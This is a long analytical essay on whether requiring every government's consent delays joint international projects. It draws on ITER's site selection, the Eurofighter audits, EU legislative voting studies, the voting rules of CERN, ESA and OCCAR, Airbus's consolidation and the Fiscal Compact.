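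Members had traditionally taken such decisions unanimously. The Commission then removed the veto by taking over ESA's financial risk, which allowed the council to decide by majority. Britain opposed the contracts on 13 June but was outvoted.

The measure in Berlin probably covered the same contracts, in which case Britain's threat delayed them by just under seven weeks. The threat may not have delayed the satellites, because officials had originally planned the tenders for 2019 and were trying to bring them forward.

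### Eighteen months to choose a site for ITER

The governments behind ITER, an experimental fusion reactor, took much longer to find an acceptable side payment. In late 2003 the project had a final design but no site. Its six members were China, the European Union, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States.

Europe first had to choose between a French site and a Spanish one. Its research ministers unanimously picked Cadarache, in southern France, on 26 November 2003, according to ITER's account *28 June 2005*. As compensation, Spain received the headquarters of the agency that would manage Europe's contributions. A Canadian group that had offered another site withdrew in December, leaving Cadarache and Rokkasho, in northern Japan, as the remaining candidates.

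Ministers met near Washington just before Christmas. According to ITER's own history, three members supported each site, with China and Russia backing Europe's. Each camp tried to win over a member of the other, which could have produced a four-to-two majority, but the members did not want to decide such a project by outvoting anyone. They called both sites excellent and asked for a study of a "broader approach", meaning further research facilities that the losing side might host.

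The two sides spent much of 2004 arguing about earthquakes and Cadarache's distance from the sea. In September, Japan proposed a division of benefits between the host and the "non-host". The EU replied in late November with its own plan for a privileged partnership. That month it also suggested that it could build the reactor with only China and Russia. In effect, the EU offered Japan compensation for losing the site and warned that Japan might otherwise be left out. If Japan believed the warning, it could no longer expect the stalemate to continue if it refused Cadarache.

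The six ITER members met in Moscow on 28 June 2005 and agreed on Cadarache as the site, about 18 months after their first meeting on where to build. They attached to the agreement the European Union and Japan's *The roles of the Host and the non-Host for the ITER Project* (2005), which sets out the terms for the losing side.

| Subject | What Japan received |
|---|---|
| Components | Japan supplies 20 per cent of the components while paying 10 per cent of the construction cost. |
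| Staff | Japan gets 20 per cent of the posts, and Europe's share falls from 50 to 40 per cent. |
| Leadership | Europe supports a suitable Japanese candidate for director-general. |
| Headquarters | Some functions move to Japan, including many council meetings. |
| Voting | Europe accepts weighted votes that prevent the host from dominating the council. |
| Research in Japan | Europe and Japan each contribute €339 million to joint fusion projects there. |
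| The next reactor | Europe supports Japan as host if countries jointly build a demonstration power reactor. |

Europe also agreed to pay half the construction cost and prepare the site. Its contribution to the projects in Japan was worth up to 8 per cent of ITER's construction cost, according to Times Higher Education's *Lengthy ITER dispute concludes in favour of France*. If €339 million was the full 8 per cent, the estimated construction cost was about €4.2 billion. The additional component work would then have brought Japanese firms about €420 million in contracts, though much less in profit.

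The negotiators wrote these terms for a "host" and a "non-host" without saying who would be which. This probably helped, because a government that hoped to host the project but feared losing had reason to treat the non-host generously. Buchanan and Tullock's case for unanimity relies on a similar uncertainty about later votes.

Japan's compensation was also less wasteful than a second factory for the same part. It funded work on a facility to test reactor materials, a research centre and an upgrade to a Japanese fusion device, all of which supported ITER's scientific aims. The transfer of component work could have been more wasteful, but the two sides were to choose the components jointly and respect Japan's wishes only if this helped the project run smoothly.

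Japan gave its consent in 2005, but it would take years to receive everything it had been promised. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2006) sets out the two sides' planned solution, a separate ten-year agreement on the research in Japan. During that time, neither side could end the agreement alone unless ITER ended or one of them left ITER, so Europe could not keep the reactor and stop paying for the research. However, the committee in charge of the research had to decide by consensus, so the deal that secured Japan's consent also created a new body in which each side had a veto.

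### Which delays come from voting?

ITER's site contest is a fairly clear case of delay caused by the need for consent, because the members had a finished design and two sites they considered excellent. Most delays have several possible causes, and the table lists a sign of each.

| Cause of delay | What to look for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Voting | A proposal is ready, but a member withholds its consent. | ITER's members took 18 months to agree on a site. |
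| Technical difficulty | Governments have approved the work, but engineers cannot finish it on time. | Complex technology held up the Eurofighter. |
| Parliamentary approval | Governments agree, but a parliament has not finished its work. | The British government had to wait for parliamentary scrutiny before it could ratify the GCAP convention. |
| Late payment | Members agree on what they need but do not provide the money. | The A400M was still a model five years after nine countries had agreed on the need for it. |

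Two delays can also overlap. Suppose a government takes eight months to approve an aircraft's new radar, while the software the radar needs is running ten months late. Removing the government's veto would not deliver the aircraft any earlier, because it would still have to wait for the software. Fixing the software would save only two months, because the aircraft would still have to wait for the radar's approval. An auditor who added the two delays would count 18 months, although the aircraft is only ten months late.

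### What auditors could establish about the Eurofighter

Britain, Germany, Italy and Spain developed the Eurofighter together from the 1980s. Britain, which calls it the Typhoon, expected its first aircraft in December 1998 and received it in June 2003, 54 months late. In *Management of the Typhoon Project* (2011), the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, attributed 22 months of the delay to problems with the collaborative arrangements and the other 32 to the complexity of the technology.

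The 22-month figure is probably the best available starting point, but it does not isolate the effect of voting. The collaborative arrangements included the contracts, the industrial consortium and the division of work, as well as the governments' need to agree. The auditors gave no separate figures for parliamentary approval or late payment.

Political and technical causes of delay are also hard to separate. The auditors added that rigid work shares had made the technical problems harder. According to The Independent, an earlier audit, published in 1995, blamed work-sharing for a three-year delay and £662 million in extra costs, and found management failures in the computer system that keeps the unstable aircraft flying. Barrie reported that the industrial consortium could not impose its authority to solve problems. If governments give a difficult task to a less suitable firm to gain a partner's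 consent, the resulting delay may later look purely technical.

The length of a delay also depends on which target date it is measured from. Keohane expected the Eurofighter to enter service seven years after its original target date, while the British auditors counted from a later target and found a delay of four and a half years.

The auditors could say even less about costs. Development and production had become £3.5 billion more expensive for Britain than planned.

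| Reason for the increase | Amount |
|---|---|
| Collaborative arrangements, obligations to partners and complex technology | £2.2 billion |
| Mainly capital charges, most of them due to delays | £1 billion |
| Changes to equipment, weapons and sensors | £332 million |

They concluded that the causes of the £2.2 billion were too closely linked to divide the amount among them, so it would be wrong to attribute all of it to unanimity.

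Consultants found that each aircraft cost about as much to produce, excluding development, as comparable types, so part of the overrun also came from original estimates that were too optimistic. Britain also cut its order from 232 aircraft to 160, which helped to push the cost of each aircraft, including development, 75 per cent above the plan, although the total cost had risen by only about 20 per cent.

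All four countries had to agree to later joint upgrades. They were supposed to decide within 40 working days but often found this difficult. The auditors compared two upgrades that let the aircraft attack ground targets.

| | Britain alone | All four countries |
|---|---|---|
| First request to industry | June 2004 | April 2005 |
| Ready for use or delivery | July 2008 | From June 2012 (forecast) |
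| Time taken | 4 years and 1 month | 7 years and 2 months |
| Cost to Britain | £119 million | £445 million |

The joint upgrade took about three years longer than the one Britain carried out alone, but it was a larger job, with newer weapons and a new pilot interface. Industry needed a year to produce an acceptable proposal. The four countries also had to agree on the use of test aircraft and equipment, a delay Britain avoided when it acted alone. The comparison suggests that shared decisions slowed the work, but it doesn't show by how much.

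There was a similar contrast in the supply of spare parts. Britain bought engine spares under its own contract with Rolls-Royce, which largely met its targets. It ordered other spares through the four-country system. Of those ordered for a deployment to the Falkland Islands, 70 per cent arrived on time, 18 per cent arrived late and 12 per cent were still missing almost a year after the aircraft had deployed. The air force had to take parts from some aircraft to keep others flying. But the joint contract had no penalties for late delivery, and governments could have added them without giving up their vetoes.

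Britain had more reason to hurry than its partners. In 2008–09 its Eurofighters flew 10,000 hours, while each other country's fleet flew fewer than 4,000. Britain also needed a ground-attack capability sooner than the others did. This fits Tsebelis's prediction that agreement becomes harder as preferences move apart, although a partner with little need for an upgrade may delay it just by giving it low priority.

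By 2011 the four countries had agreed to merge 12 support and upgrade contracts into four and were planning future upgrades in smaller steps. Britain hoped to halve the time and cost of each upgrade, but the partners would still have to approve it by consensus.

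## Do more partners and more vetoes measurably slow decisions down?

Britain's auditors could not say how much sooner the Eurofighter would have arrived with fewer partners, because nobody built the same aircraft with two countries instead of four. There are few multinational projects, which limits what comparing them can show. Studies of legislation, which have thousands of cases, find that unanimity slows decisions, but they disagree about how much changing the voting rule speeds them up.

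### What Hartley and Braddon found

One rule of thumb estimates the length of a joint programme by multiplying the length of a national one by the cube root of the number of partners. Matthews and Al-Saadi (2021), in *Organisational Complexity of the Eurofighter Typhoon Collaborative Supply Chain*, trace it to a French official's rough formula from the 1970s. If one country could develop an aircraft in ten years, two would need 12.6 years and four would need 15.9. The rule therefore predicts a delay with only two partners, whereas critics of joint programmes often assume that two countries can work together efficiently and that trouble starts with the third.

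Hartley and Braddon (2014), in *Collaborative projects and the number of partner nations*, tested whether defence and aerospace programmes become less efficient as the number of partner nations grows. They measured efficiency by development time and found no evidence that more partners made it worse. A regression on a limited sample gave a similar result, as did a comparison of Boeing with Airbus, which began as a consortium of companies from several European countries. Hartley and Braddon concluded that there was no simple linear relationship between the number of partners and efficiency, and acknowledged that poor data made the question hard to test.

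A small sample can miss a real slowdown, as a hypothetical study shows. It compares ten programmes with two partners and ten with four. The two-partner programmes take ten years on average, and the standard deviation in each group is four years because some aircraft are harder to build than others. If the cube-root rule is right, doubling the number of partners adds 2.6 years, but the study would have less than a one-in-three chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. A four-in-five chance would require roughly 75 programmes. Europe started only 59 joint procurement projects between the early 1950s and 2008, according to a count cited by Kanniainen and Lehtonen (2018) in *Joint Procurements in Building National Defence*.

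The same 20 programmes would almost certainly reveal an effect that doubled development time. A small study can therefore cast doubt on a very large effect but not on a moderate one. The Airbus comparison is even weaker evidence about vetoes because it involves only two manufacturers. Airbus also sells to airlines that can buy from Boeing instead, which gives its partners a commercial reason to settle disputes quickly.

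Development time also leaves out much of what worries critics, including cost and the years that governments spend negotiating before launch. A project that collapses, as the Franco-German fighter did, has no completed development time to measure.

The Atlantic Council's *A Better Business Model for Transnational Armaments Cooperation* reports a 1999 finding by the consultants McKinsey that the schedules of joint projects slipped 30 per cent more than those of comparable national projects. This does not contradict Hartley and Braddon, because slippage depends on the original plan. If two projects each take ten years, the one planned for eight slips further than the one planned for nine. McKinsey also did not compare small partnerships with large ones. The way partners divide the work may matter more than how many there are. A 2016 comment published by the French institute IRIS, drawing on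 Hartley's work, attributed the inefficiency of European projects to work-sharing and bureaucracy.

### Why extra partners might not add delay

Veto-player theory could be right even if Hartley and Braddon are right. A new partner changes nothing if the existing partners absorb it, as Tsebelis noted again in *The European Convention and the Rome and Brussels IGCs* (2005). A study that only counts partners does not separate absorbed partners from those that make agreement harder. But this defence of the theory is too easy if an analyst decides afterwards that every partner that caused no delay must have been absorbed.

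Governments also choose which projects to join. Kanniainen and Lehtonen list 11 attempts by European countries to buy existing military equipment together, three of which were cancelled. Denmark left a Nordic helicopter purchase, and most of the countries first involved in a plan for shared tanker aircraft pulled out. A researcher who looked only at completed purchases would see only the groups that had managed to agree. If large groups go ahead only when their members want unusually similar things, their size will not appear to slow decisions.

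Finally, one partner may decide for the rest. Kanniainen and Lehtonen note that when a large buyer dominates a purchasing group, smaller buyers tend to use its contracts. The American-led Joint Strike Fighter may be an example. *Capturing Fortress Europe* describes how the programme attracted foreign governments and firms by offering them work and technology. Partners that join for those benefits may have little say over the design, so counting each as a veto player would be a mistake.

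These explanations have different implications, which a researcher could check with better records.

| Explanation | What should be true | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption | Delay rises with the distance between the most extreme partners, whatever their number. | Each government's requirements, recorded before negotiations |
| Selection | Large groups abandon more plans or lose more members before launch. | All proposed projects, including those that never started |
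| Dominant partner | Extra partners cause delay only where they can refuse a decision. | Voting rules, payments, and changes that partners tried to block |

All three could be true of the same project, so the researcher would need all of these records for one set of projects.

### What happened when Europe's voting rules changed

Tsebelis tested his theory in 1999 on laws about working time and working conditions in fifteen West European countries between 1981 and 1991. He found that governments produced fewer significant laws when their parties were further apart ideologically. Governments whose parties were close together varied more, with some passing many such laws and others few. This fits his claim that distant veto players prevent change but close ones do not guarantee it. The study counted laws but did not measure how long each took.

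The European Union offers a more direct test. Its Commission proposes laws, and the treaty article each proposal is based on determines whether national ministers in the Council decide by unanimity or by qualified majority. Researchers count the days from proposal to adoption using survival analysis, which can include proposals still waiting for a decision.

Golub's *In the Shadow of the Vote?* (1999) examined 1,262 proposals from 1974 to 1995 for directives, which set goals that member states must write into national law. Up to 1979, proposals open to majority voting took 74 per cent less time than those that required unanimity. This surprised many scholars, who believed that every government had gained a veto in practice from the Luxembourg Compromise of 1966, in which France insisted on unanimity whenever very important interests were at stake.

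Those scholars had pointed out how rarely ministers voted. Golub and Ovádek (2024), in *Informal procedures, institutional change, and EU decision-making*, reply that a government may compromise because it knows that others could outvote it, so the possibility of a vote can have an effect even when no vote takes place. They found that the formal rules worked as expected both before and after 1974, when heads of government announced that they would stop seeking unanimity on everything. This finding challenges Scharpf's view that members behave as if they all have a veto even when the law allows a majority to decide.

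Golub's estimates suggest that majority voting lost most of its speed advantage after 1979. Decisions took 38 per cent longer than before under unanimity and 362 per cent longer under majority voting, which left majority voting only 13 per cent faster. He attributed the change to Margaret Thatcher's arrival as British prime minister and her fight over the Community budget. But his measure only separated proposals made before 1979 from later ones, so it would also capture the effects of other changes at about that time, such as the recession.

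Schulz and König (2000), in *Institutional Reform and Decision-Making Efficiency in the European Union*, found a much larger advantage. They studied 5,183 proposals for all types of binding legislation from 1984 to 1994, and estimated that those requiring unanimity took more than 4.8 times as long. They criticised Golub for studying only directives, which made up less than a fifth of the Union's output, and for not allowing for differences between policy areas. Their figure may overstate the effect of unanimity, because governments tend to keep it for the subjects on which they most fear losing. Controlling for broad policy areas such as trade and agriculture can correct for only part of this.

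The two studies also disagree about the Single European Act. The Act extended majority voting from 1987 and gave the European Parliament a formal role in much of the legislation. Both studies found that Parliament's involvement slowed decisions. The table combines their separate estimates, setting the time for a unanimous decision with no formal role for Parliament at 100.

| Procedure | Golub, directives after 1979 | Schulz and König, all binding laws |
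|---|---|---|
| Unanimity, no formal role for Parliament | 100 | 100 |
| Majority voting, no formal role for Parliament | 87 | 21 |
| Majority voting, formal role for Parliament | 215 | 80 |

A proposal that moved from the first procedure to the last took a fifth less time on Schulz and König's figures, but about twice as long on Golub's. Golub's column is rough because it treats every effect he could not distinguish from zero as zero, and its last row covers only the procedure that the 1987 reform introduced. Even so, it helps explain why he saw no general improvement, although more than 80 per cent of new proposals for directives were open to majority voting by 1988. Schulz and König called the reform effective and rejected Scharpf's doubts about majority voting. But in their data, too, the median time rose from around 110 days for proposals made in the mid-1980s to 392 days for those made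 in 1993, after governments had removed some vetoes but added another body to satisfy.

Later work narrowed the dispute without ending it. Golub (2007) reanalysed important legislation with a different statistical model and found that majority voting had sped up its adoption throughout the Union's history. König (2008) objected that a separate reanalysis, by Golub and Steunenberg, contradicted previous findings on majority voting after the Single European Act. He also called the conclusions about enlargement and Thatcher speculative, because they did not rest on any measure of governments' preferences. Häge (2012) nevertheless found agreement across the existing studies that the possibility of a majority vote made decisions faster. It is less certain that this advantage has lasted since the Union's large enlargement in 2004.

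### Does distance matter more than number?

König (2007), in *Divergence or convergence?*, estimated governments' positions from their governing parties' manifestos and calculated the distance between the two most extreme governments in each policy area. Across 9,131 proposals from 1984 to 1999, greater distance meant slower decisions on agriculture, trade and the internal market. Majority voting again made decisions faster.

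König's study is probably the closest statistical test of Tsebelis's idea that distance causes delay, but its measure of distance is crude. For example, König inferred a government's position on the internal market from what its parties had written about personal freedom, decentralisation and free enterprise. Such statements may reveal little about the government's view of a particular proposal on product standards.

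The number of members has had a less consistent effect. After Spain and Portugal joined in 1986, less than 10 per cent of possible combinations of members had enough votes to pass a law by qualified majority, down from nearly 22 per cent before 1973. Golub (1999) found that neither their entry nor that of Greece in 1981 slowed decisions, and Golub (2007) found that enlargement had sped up important laws. But Hertz and Leuffen (2011), in *Too big to run?*, argued that more members make decisions harder to organise. Toshkov (2017) found that the eastern enlargement had a rather limited effect on how many laws the Union produced and how long they took, and warned that this effect was extremely hard to separate from that of other changes at the time.

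Golub suggested that enlargement might do little harm because countries must show that they support and can apply existing European law before they join. Similar selection could explain Hartley and Braddon's result. In both cases, the countries most likely to cause trouble may never have joined.

### Why a faster vote may not mean a faster aircraft

The legislative studies measure how long it takes to reach a decision, which is only part of the time it takes to build something. Suppose an aircraft needs six joint decisions during development, and each takes two months by majority vote. If unanimity makes each one take 4.8 times as long, the six will take almost 58 months instead of 12. The aircraft will arrive nearly four years later if all work stops while governments negotiate, but it may not be late at all if the engineers have enough other work to do in the meantime.

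A partner outvoted on an aircraft's design can withhold money or engineers, as Dassault could have done, whereas a government outvoted on a European law must still obey it, and a court can enforce it.

Law-making also has advantages that many joint projects lack. The Commission drafts a common text for ministers. Ministers handle hundreds of proposals a year, so a country that gives way on one can hope for a concession on another. Partners in an aircraft project make fewer decisions and have less to exchange. For all these reasons, the figure of 4.8 does not show how much sooner a joint project would finish without vetoes. The finding that distance between governments causes delay is more likely to apply to joint projects, because it does not depend on features specific to law-making.

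### Does unanimity cause deadlock or excuse it?

Unanimity may also get the blame for deadlocks that would have happened under any voting rule. Pirozzi (2026), in *Shadows of Unanimity*, argues that governments often use it as an excuse when they lack the will to act. Her main example is the European Union's association agreement with Israel. Spain, Ireland and Belgium wanted to suspend the agreement over human rights violations in Gaza, but suspension required unanimity and several governments openly opposed it. In September 2025 the Commission proposed suspending just the trade part, which required only a qualified majority. The Council had still not approved the proposal when Pirozzi wrote in July 2026.

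The example is persuasive because the rule changed while the subject stayed much the same. But Germany and Italy opposed full suspension, as did Hungary, Austria and the Czech Republic, and majority voting is least likely to help when opposition is that broad.

Another of Pirozzi's cases supports the reply that the voting rule decides whether a disagreement can stop everyone. In February 2026 a group of member states agreed to lend Ukraine €90 billion through a procedure that let them go ahead without the others. The loan also required a change to the Union's long-term budget rules, which needed the consent of all 27 members, and Hungary blocked it. The Council approved the change on 23 April, after Viktor Orbán's government lost an election. Hungary's disagreement was genuine, but it could hold up the loan only because the budget change required unanimity.

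Suppose the five governments in the earlier supercomputer example have 40, 25, 15, 10 and 10 votes, and a decision needs 65. A government with 10 votes cannot stop an upgrade that the others want. If the governments with 25 and 15 votes both object, the other three have only 60 votes and the upgrade fails. A unanimity rule would block the upgrade in both cases, but it would cause the deadlock only in the first, where the weighted vote would have passed the upgrade.

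Counting opponents this way requires knowing who they are, and a unanimity rule can make that harder. When one government has openly promised a veto, others that dislike the proposal can stay silent and let it take the blame. Some of them might oppose the proposal openly if their votes were needed to stop it. Pirozzi also expects majority voting to help because a government that might be outvoted has more reason to negotiate and look for allies.

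## Which rules let joint projects decide without everyone's consent?

Governments can sometimes arrange a decision so that it does not need a reluctant partner's consent. The European Union has done this often enough for researchers to classify the methods. The founders of several scientific and industrial projects used similar methods, and their treaties show which decisions one member can still block.

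### How the European Union gets around a veto

In *The EU's Decision Traps*, Falkner (2011) brought together studies of nine policy fields to see how the Union escapes Scharpf's joint-decision trap. She and her co-authors examined four main ways out.

The most powerful rule allows decisions by a supranational body, which can bind governments without their agreement. Martinsen and Falkner (2011), in *Social Policy*, give the example of health care, which governments had always treated as a national matter. In 1998 the European Court of Justice ruled, in cases about spectacles and dental treatment, that health care was a service covered by the rules of the common market. Later rulings let patients get treatment outside hospital in another member state without prior permission. No government had wanted this. Germany's health minister warned that the new case law threatened the country's health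 system, and there were calls to amend the treaty. Governments never did so. An amendment would have needed everyone's consent, so the unanimity requirement now protected the court's decision.

A second escape is to choose a legal basis that allows a majority vote. In 1986 governments agreed to decide by qualified majority on health and safety at work. Margaret Thatcher thought the provision too technical to matter. But its key terms were vague, and the other governments later used it to limit working hours, which would otherwise have required a unanimous vote.

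Governments can also move a decision to another forum. Since 1992, European employers' groups and trade unions have been able to negotiate social policy agreements and ask ministers to make them law. By 2011 they had produced only three binding agreements covering all industries, on parental leave, part-time work and fixed-term contracts. Employers seemed willing to compromise mainly when they expected a law anyway or wanted to preserve the procedure.

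The last escape is socialisation, in which people who negotiate with one another for years come to accept common standards. According to Leiren's review of the book, its chapter on foreign policy found that large states had to show commitment to be taken seriously, and that governments sometimes gave up their initial preferences.

Leiren also pointed out that most chapters studied only cases in which governments had escaped, and seldom considered other explanations. The book is therefore good evidence that these escapes exist but cannot show how often they work. In his chapter, Scharpf kept his original model but accepted that it should treat the Commission and the Court as players with their own strategies.

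Falkner concluded that escapes from the joint-decision trap are often unavailable when a problem is most pressing, because politicians cannot quickly bring most of them about. Ministers cannot build trust in a week or order a court to take a suitable case. In a later article on the euro crisis, Falkner examined how governments had passed financial reforms that they had blocked for years. An emergency can thus change what governments will accept, as Scharpf had expected, but it does not reliably allow the others to proceed when one government still refuses.

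Gheyle (2022), in *Evading Vetoes*, studied what he called the politicised decision trap, in which public attention makes a veto harder to give up. He distinguished three ways for negotiators to escape it. They can anticipate a veto before it forms, engage with opponents during the talks, or defuse a veto after the talks end. The European Commission anticipated vetoes by splitting trade agreements, so that a dispute over the most controversial part could not hold up the rest. It engaged with opponents by explaining the agreements and presenting them differently.

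The trade agreement between the EU and Canada is an example of a veto that was overcome. Belgium could not sign it without the consent of its regions, and in October 2016 the French-speaking region of Wallonia refused. Gheyle's *The Curious Non-Stalemate of EU Trade Policy* recounts that Wallonia gave way after about ten days of pressure and the addition of a legal text on how to interpret the agreement. Most of the other disputed trade agreements also went through, but the one planned with the United States did not.

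### What a majority can decide at CERN, ESA and OCCAR

Founders of a joint project can agree on similar ways out of deadlock before any dispute begins. They can let an agency decide some matters, specify others that a majority can settle, or allow a smaller group to go ahead without the rest. They can also set up technical committees whose members work together for years.

The table compares the rules of three organisations. The rules of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, come from its *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), as amended in 1971. Those of the European Space Agency (ESA) come from the text of its convention reproduced by JAXA, Japan's space agency. Those of OCCAR, the arms-procurement agency, come from its 1998 convention, published by the Foreign and Commonwealth Office (2007), and a later amendment.

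| Decision | CERN | ESA | OCCAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start a new programme | Two-thirds of all members | A majority of all members, for an optional programme | Fails if members with ten votes object |
| Adopt the annual budget | Two-thirds of members present and voting | Two-thirds of all members, or of the participants for a programme budget | Unanimity, unless a programme has its own rule |
| Admit a new member | Unanimity | Unanimity | Fails if members with ten votes object |
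| Amend the founding treaty | Every member must accept | Every member must accept | Every member must accept |
| Decide a matter the treaty does not mention | A majority of members present and voting | A majority of members present and voting | Unanimity |

The rule in the last row determines whether members can choose a convenient legal basis, as they do in the Union. According to the text published by the UK government, OCCAR members must also agree unanimously to settle a dispute over which voting rule applies. A member that fears losing a majority vote can therefore try to turn the matter into one that needs its consent.

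CERN gives each member one vote, whatever it pays, whereas EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing partnership, weights some votes by contribution. Starting a new CERN programme takes two-thirds of the members, so if there were 24, 16 could start one over the objections of the other eight. Decisions about an existing programme also need the agreement of two-thirds of its participants, so members outside the programme cannot impose a change on the states that pay for it.

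The convention gives each participant a veto over changes to some financial commitments. The council needs only a two-thirds majority to cap the share of a programme's cost that any one member must pay, but it cannot change the cap if any participant votes against the change. The same rules apply when the council sets a minimum period of participation and a limit on spending during that period.

CERN's members have sometimes waited for the consent of countries they could have outvoted. In June 1994, 17 of the 19 member states were ready to approve the Large Hadron Collider, which became the world's largest particle accelerator. Germany and the United Kingdom held out because they wanted the host countries, France and Switzerland, to pay more. Two votes out of 19 could not have blocked a two-thirds majority, but the other members needed German and British money. The council approved the collider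 that December, after the hosts agreed to contribute extra.

OCCAR has moved less far from unanimity, since each founder's ten votes are still enough to block a new programme. The existing members decide how many votes a newcomer gets, and a newcomer with fewer than ten needs an ally to stop any decision that ten votes can block. A simple majority of votes is enough only to set up or dissolve a committee.

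OCCAR's rule that only participants decide on a programme does more to reduce the number of vetoes. If six states belong to the organisation and three are buying a vehicle together, only those three have to agree on its design. Members also gave up calculating fair return separately for each programme and promised to balance work and payments across several programmes and years. A country can then accept little work on the vehicle and receive more on a missile later. This gives governments more to exchange, but they have to trust that the later work will come.

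### How ESA lets unwilling members stay out

ESA relies more on letting members opt out than on outvoting them. Its convention (United Nations, 1983) separates mandatory activities from optional ones. Every member takes part in the mandatory activities, which include technological research and the scientific programme. Members must agree unanimously on five-year funding for these activities, so any government can veto an increase.

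A majority can accept an optional programme, such as a new rocket. Under the convention's rules, set out in JAXA's *Annex III*, a member must say so within three months if it does not want to take part. The remaining states then agree on the phases, the expected cost and each participant's share. A state that cannot accept those terms drops out, and the others can continue.

The programme can start a new phase only if at least two-thirds of its participants vote in favour and those participants provide at least two-thirds of the money. Suppose six states provide 40, 20, 15, 10, 10 and 5 per cent of the money. If the largest payer votes against, the other five meet the first requirement but provide only 60 per cent of the money, so the vote fails. Any state that pays more than a third can therefore veto a new phase.

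But this veto is weaker than one under unanimity, because the states that want to continue may arrange to do so themselves. If the five states continue without changing the plan, each has to pay two-thirds more, so the state that paid 20 per cent now pays about 33. If they decide that this is too much, the largest payer can in practice end the programme by withdrawing, although it has no right to forbid it.

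The rules also allow a participant to leave because of rising costs only if the total overrun exceeds 20 per cent. For example, all participants in a programme budgeted at €500 million must accept an increase to €600 million, but any of them may withdraw if the cost goes higher. Increases that only reflect inflation follow a separate procedure. A state that leaves must still pay its share of contracts already approved for the current phase. The participants can also agree unanimously at the start that anyone who leaves will pay its full share of the original budget.

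ESA's members still use this system, and confirmed their latest contributions in Bremen in November 2025 (European Space Agency, *Subscription to optional programmes at the CM25*, 2025). Their freedom to choose programmes also gives them influence over the work. In the 2019 round, for example, Belgium declared that much of its money for a technology programme was meant for cybersecurity at the agency's centre in Belgium (European Space Agency, 2019). Optional participation removes one kind of veto, but each government can still attach conditions to its money. The dispute over the Ariane 6 boosters showed that these conditions can make the work less efficient.

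An optional programme works well if the unwilling states are not essential and the others can keep the benefits to themselves or do not mind sharing them. Five states can build a satellite without a sixth, but they cannot easily create a common technical standard if the sixth has the largest market and keeps its own standard.

A group can also act outside the existing organisation by signing a separate treaty. *The governance and funding of European rearmament* (2025), a paper from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, proposed that willing European states create a European Defence Mechanism to buy weapons jointly and own expensive shared equipment, such as military satellites. Britain could join, and EU members that did not want closer cooperation could stay out. Members would have to stop favouring their own arms companies, which would make the arrangement more efficient but might keep out states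 with large arms industries, whose orders the mechanism would need most.

### How Airbus became a single company

Airbus instead merged its partners. It began in 1970 as a *groupement d'intérêt économique*, a French legal form for companies that work together but remain separate. French and German manufacturers founded it, and Spain's CASA and British Aerospace joined later. Each partner built sections of the aircraft in its own factories and sold them to the consortium, which sold the finished aircraft to airlines. The partners kept their costs secret from one another, and the consortium's managers had no authority to move work between the partners' factories.

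In 2000 the French, German and Spanish partners merged to form EADS. Airbus became a single company in 2001, owned 80 per cent by EADS and 20 per cent by the British company BAE Systems, which sold its stake in 2006.

A merger changes what the partners want as well as how many of them must agree. Suppose moving production of a wing part would save the rest of the group €50 million but cost the factory that now makes it €20 million. If a separate company owns that factory, the company will refuse unless the others compensate it. If the partners all own shares in one company, they all gain from the net saving of €30 million, whichever factory does the work.

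Turning Airbus from a consortium into a single company removed the partners' vetoes over design, budgets and suppliers only gradually. EADS, its parent company, had both a French and a German chief executive until 2007. Engineers in Hamburg and Toulouse continued to use different versions of their design software, and wiring that did not fit helped delay the A380, a very large airliner, by about two years.

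In 2012 EADS and BAE Systems abandoned a planned merger when the British, French and German governments could not agree on it. The following year EADS ended a shareholders' pact that had given French and German interests joint control. This gave managers more freedom, though governments could still press the company over jobs and military work.

Airbus is a promising example for projects that sell to many customers and can share a profit, but it is harder to copy for a weapon that only the partners will buy. A government cannot exchange its defence needs for shares, and the merged company would still depend on each government for orders. The merger even complicated FCAS, because Airbus represented two countries and Dassault feared that the two would outvote it.

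### A treaty that did not need every signature

In December 2011 EU leaders wanted to tighten the rules on government debt and deficits, but amending the EU's treaties required unanimity. The British prime minister, David Cameron, threatened to block a change unless he got certain safeguards, according to the European Policy Centre's *Post Summit Analysis* (2011). One of these would have replaced majority voting with unanimity on various financial matters. Cameron was asking for new vetoes in return for not using an existing one, much as the German Länder had done in their constitutional talks.

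In March 2012, 25 of the 27 EU members moved to a different forum and signed a separate agreement, the Fiscal Compact, which required countries to keep their budgets balanced or nearly so. Britain and the Czech Republic did not sign.

Even with the two unwilling states left out, any of the signatories might still fail to ratify. The *Treaty on Stability, Coordination and Governance in the Economic and Monetary Union* (published by the Irish Department of Foreign Affairs, 2013) therefore provided that it would take effect once 12 of the 17 euro countries had ratified it, and would bind only the countries that had ratified.

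The negotiators changed the number of ratifications the treaty needed to take effect. According to Kreilinger (2012), an early draft required nine, the next 15, and a later one 12. With a threshold of nine, eight euro countries could have stayed out without stopping the treaty, compared with only two under a threshold of 15. The final threshold of 12 allowed five to stay out.

The treaty needed all of that allowance. Finland became the twelfth euro country to ratify in December 2012, judging by a list in The Journal's *Fiscal Compact will enter into force on 1 January 2013*. Belgium, Luxembourg, Malta, the Netherlands and Slovakia had not yet finished. The treaty took effect on 1 January 2013, which it would not have done under the draft that required 15.

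Countries also had a financial reason not to delay ratifying the treaty. From March 2013, only those that had ratified could receive new loans from the euro countries' rescue fund, so a government that expected to need help could no longer reject the treaty and keep everything else as it was.

George Tsebelis and Hyeonho Hahm, quoted in *Italy and the Fiscal Compact*, called the speed of the negotiations "an unprecedented achievement". They traced the text through six drafts to see how governments with a veto came to accept it, and distinguished three methods. Negotiators can use compensation, adding an issue on which a government can gain what it loses elsewhere. They can use compromise, settling on a position between the players on the existing issues. They can also use elimination, removing a disputed issue by narrowing the text or making it vaguer.

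Suppose the three states with the shared research facility also disagree about its opening hours. They can let one state set the hours in return for agreeing to a larger building, choose hours halfway between their demands, or eliminate the disagreement from the text by writing only that the facility will open at "suitable times". Tsebelis and Hahm found that countries reached agreement on the Fiscal Compact mostly through elimination.

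Elimination makes agreement easier partly by leaving less to agree on. The states in the example may repeat the argument when they have to print a timetable. *From Fiscal Compact to Fiscal Union?* (2017) judged the Fiscal Compact rather symbolic compared with the EU laws on deficits governments had adopted separately. The treaty is therefore strong evidence that a group can bring a treaty into force without everyone, but weaker evidence that it can settle its hardest disputes that way.

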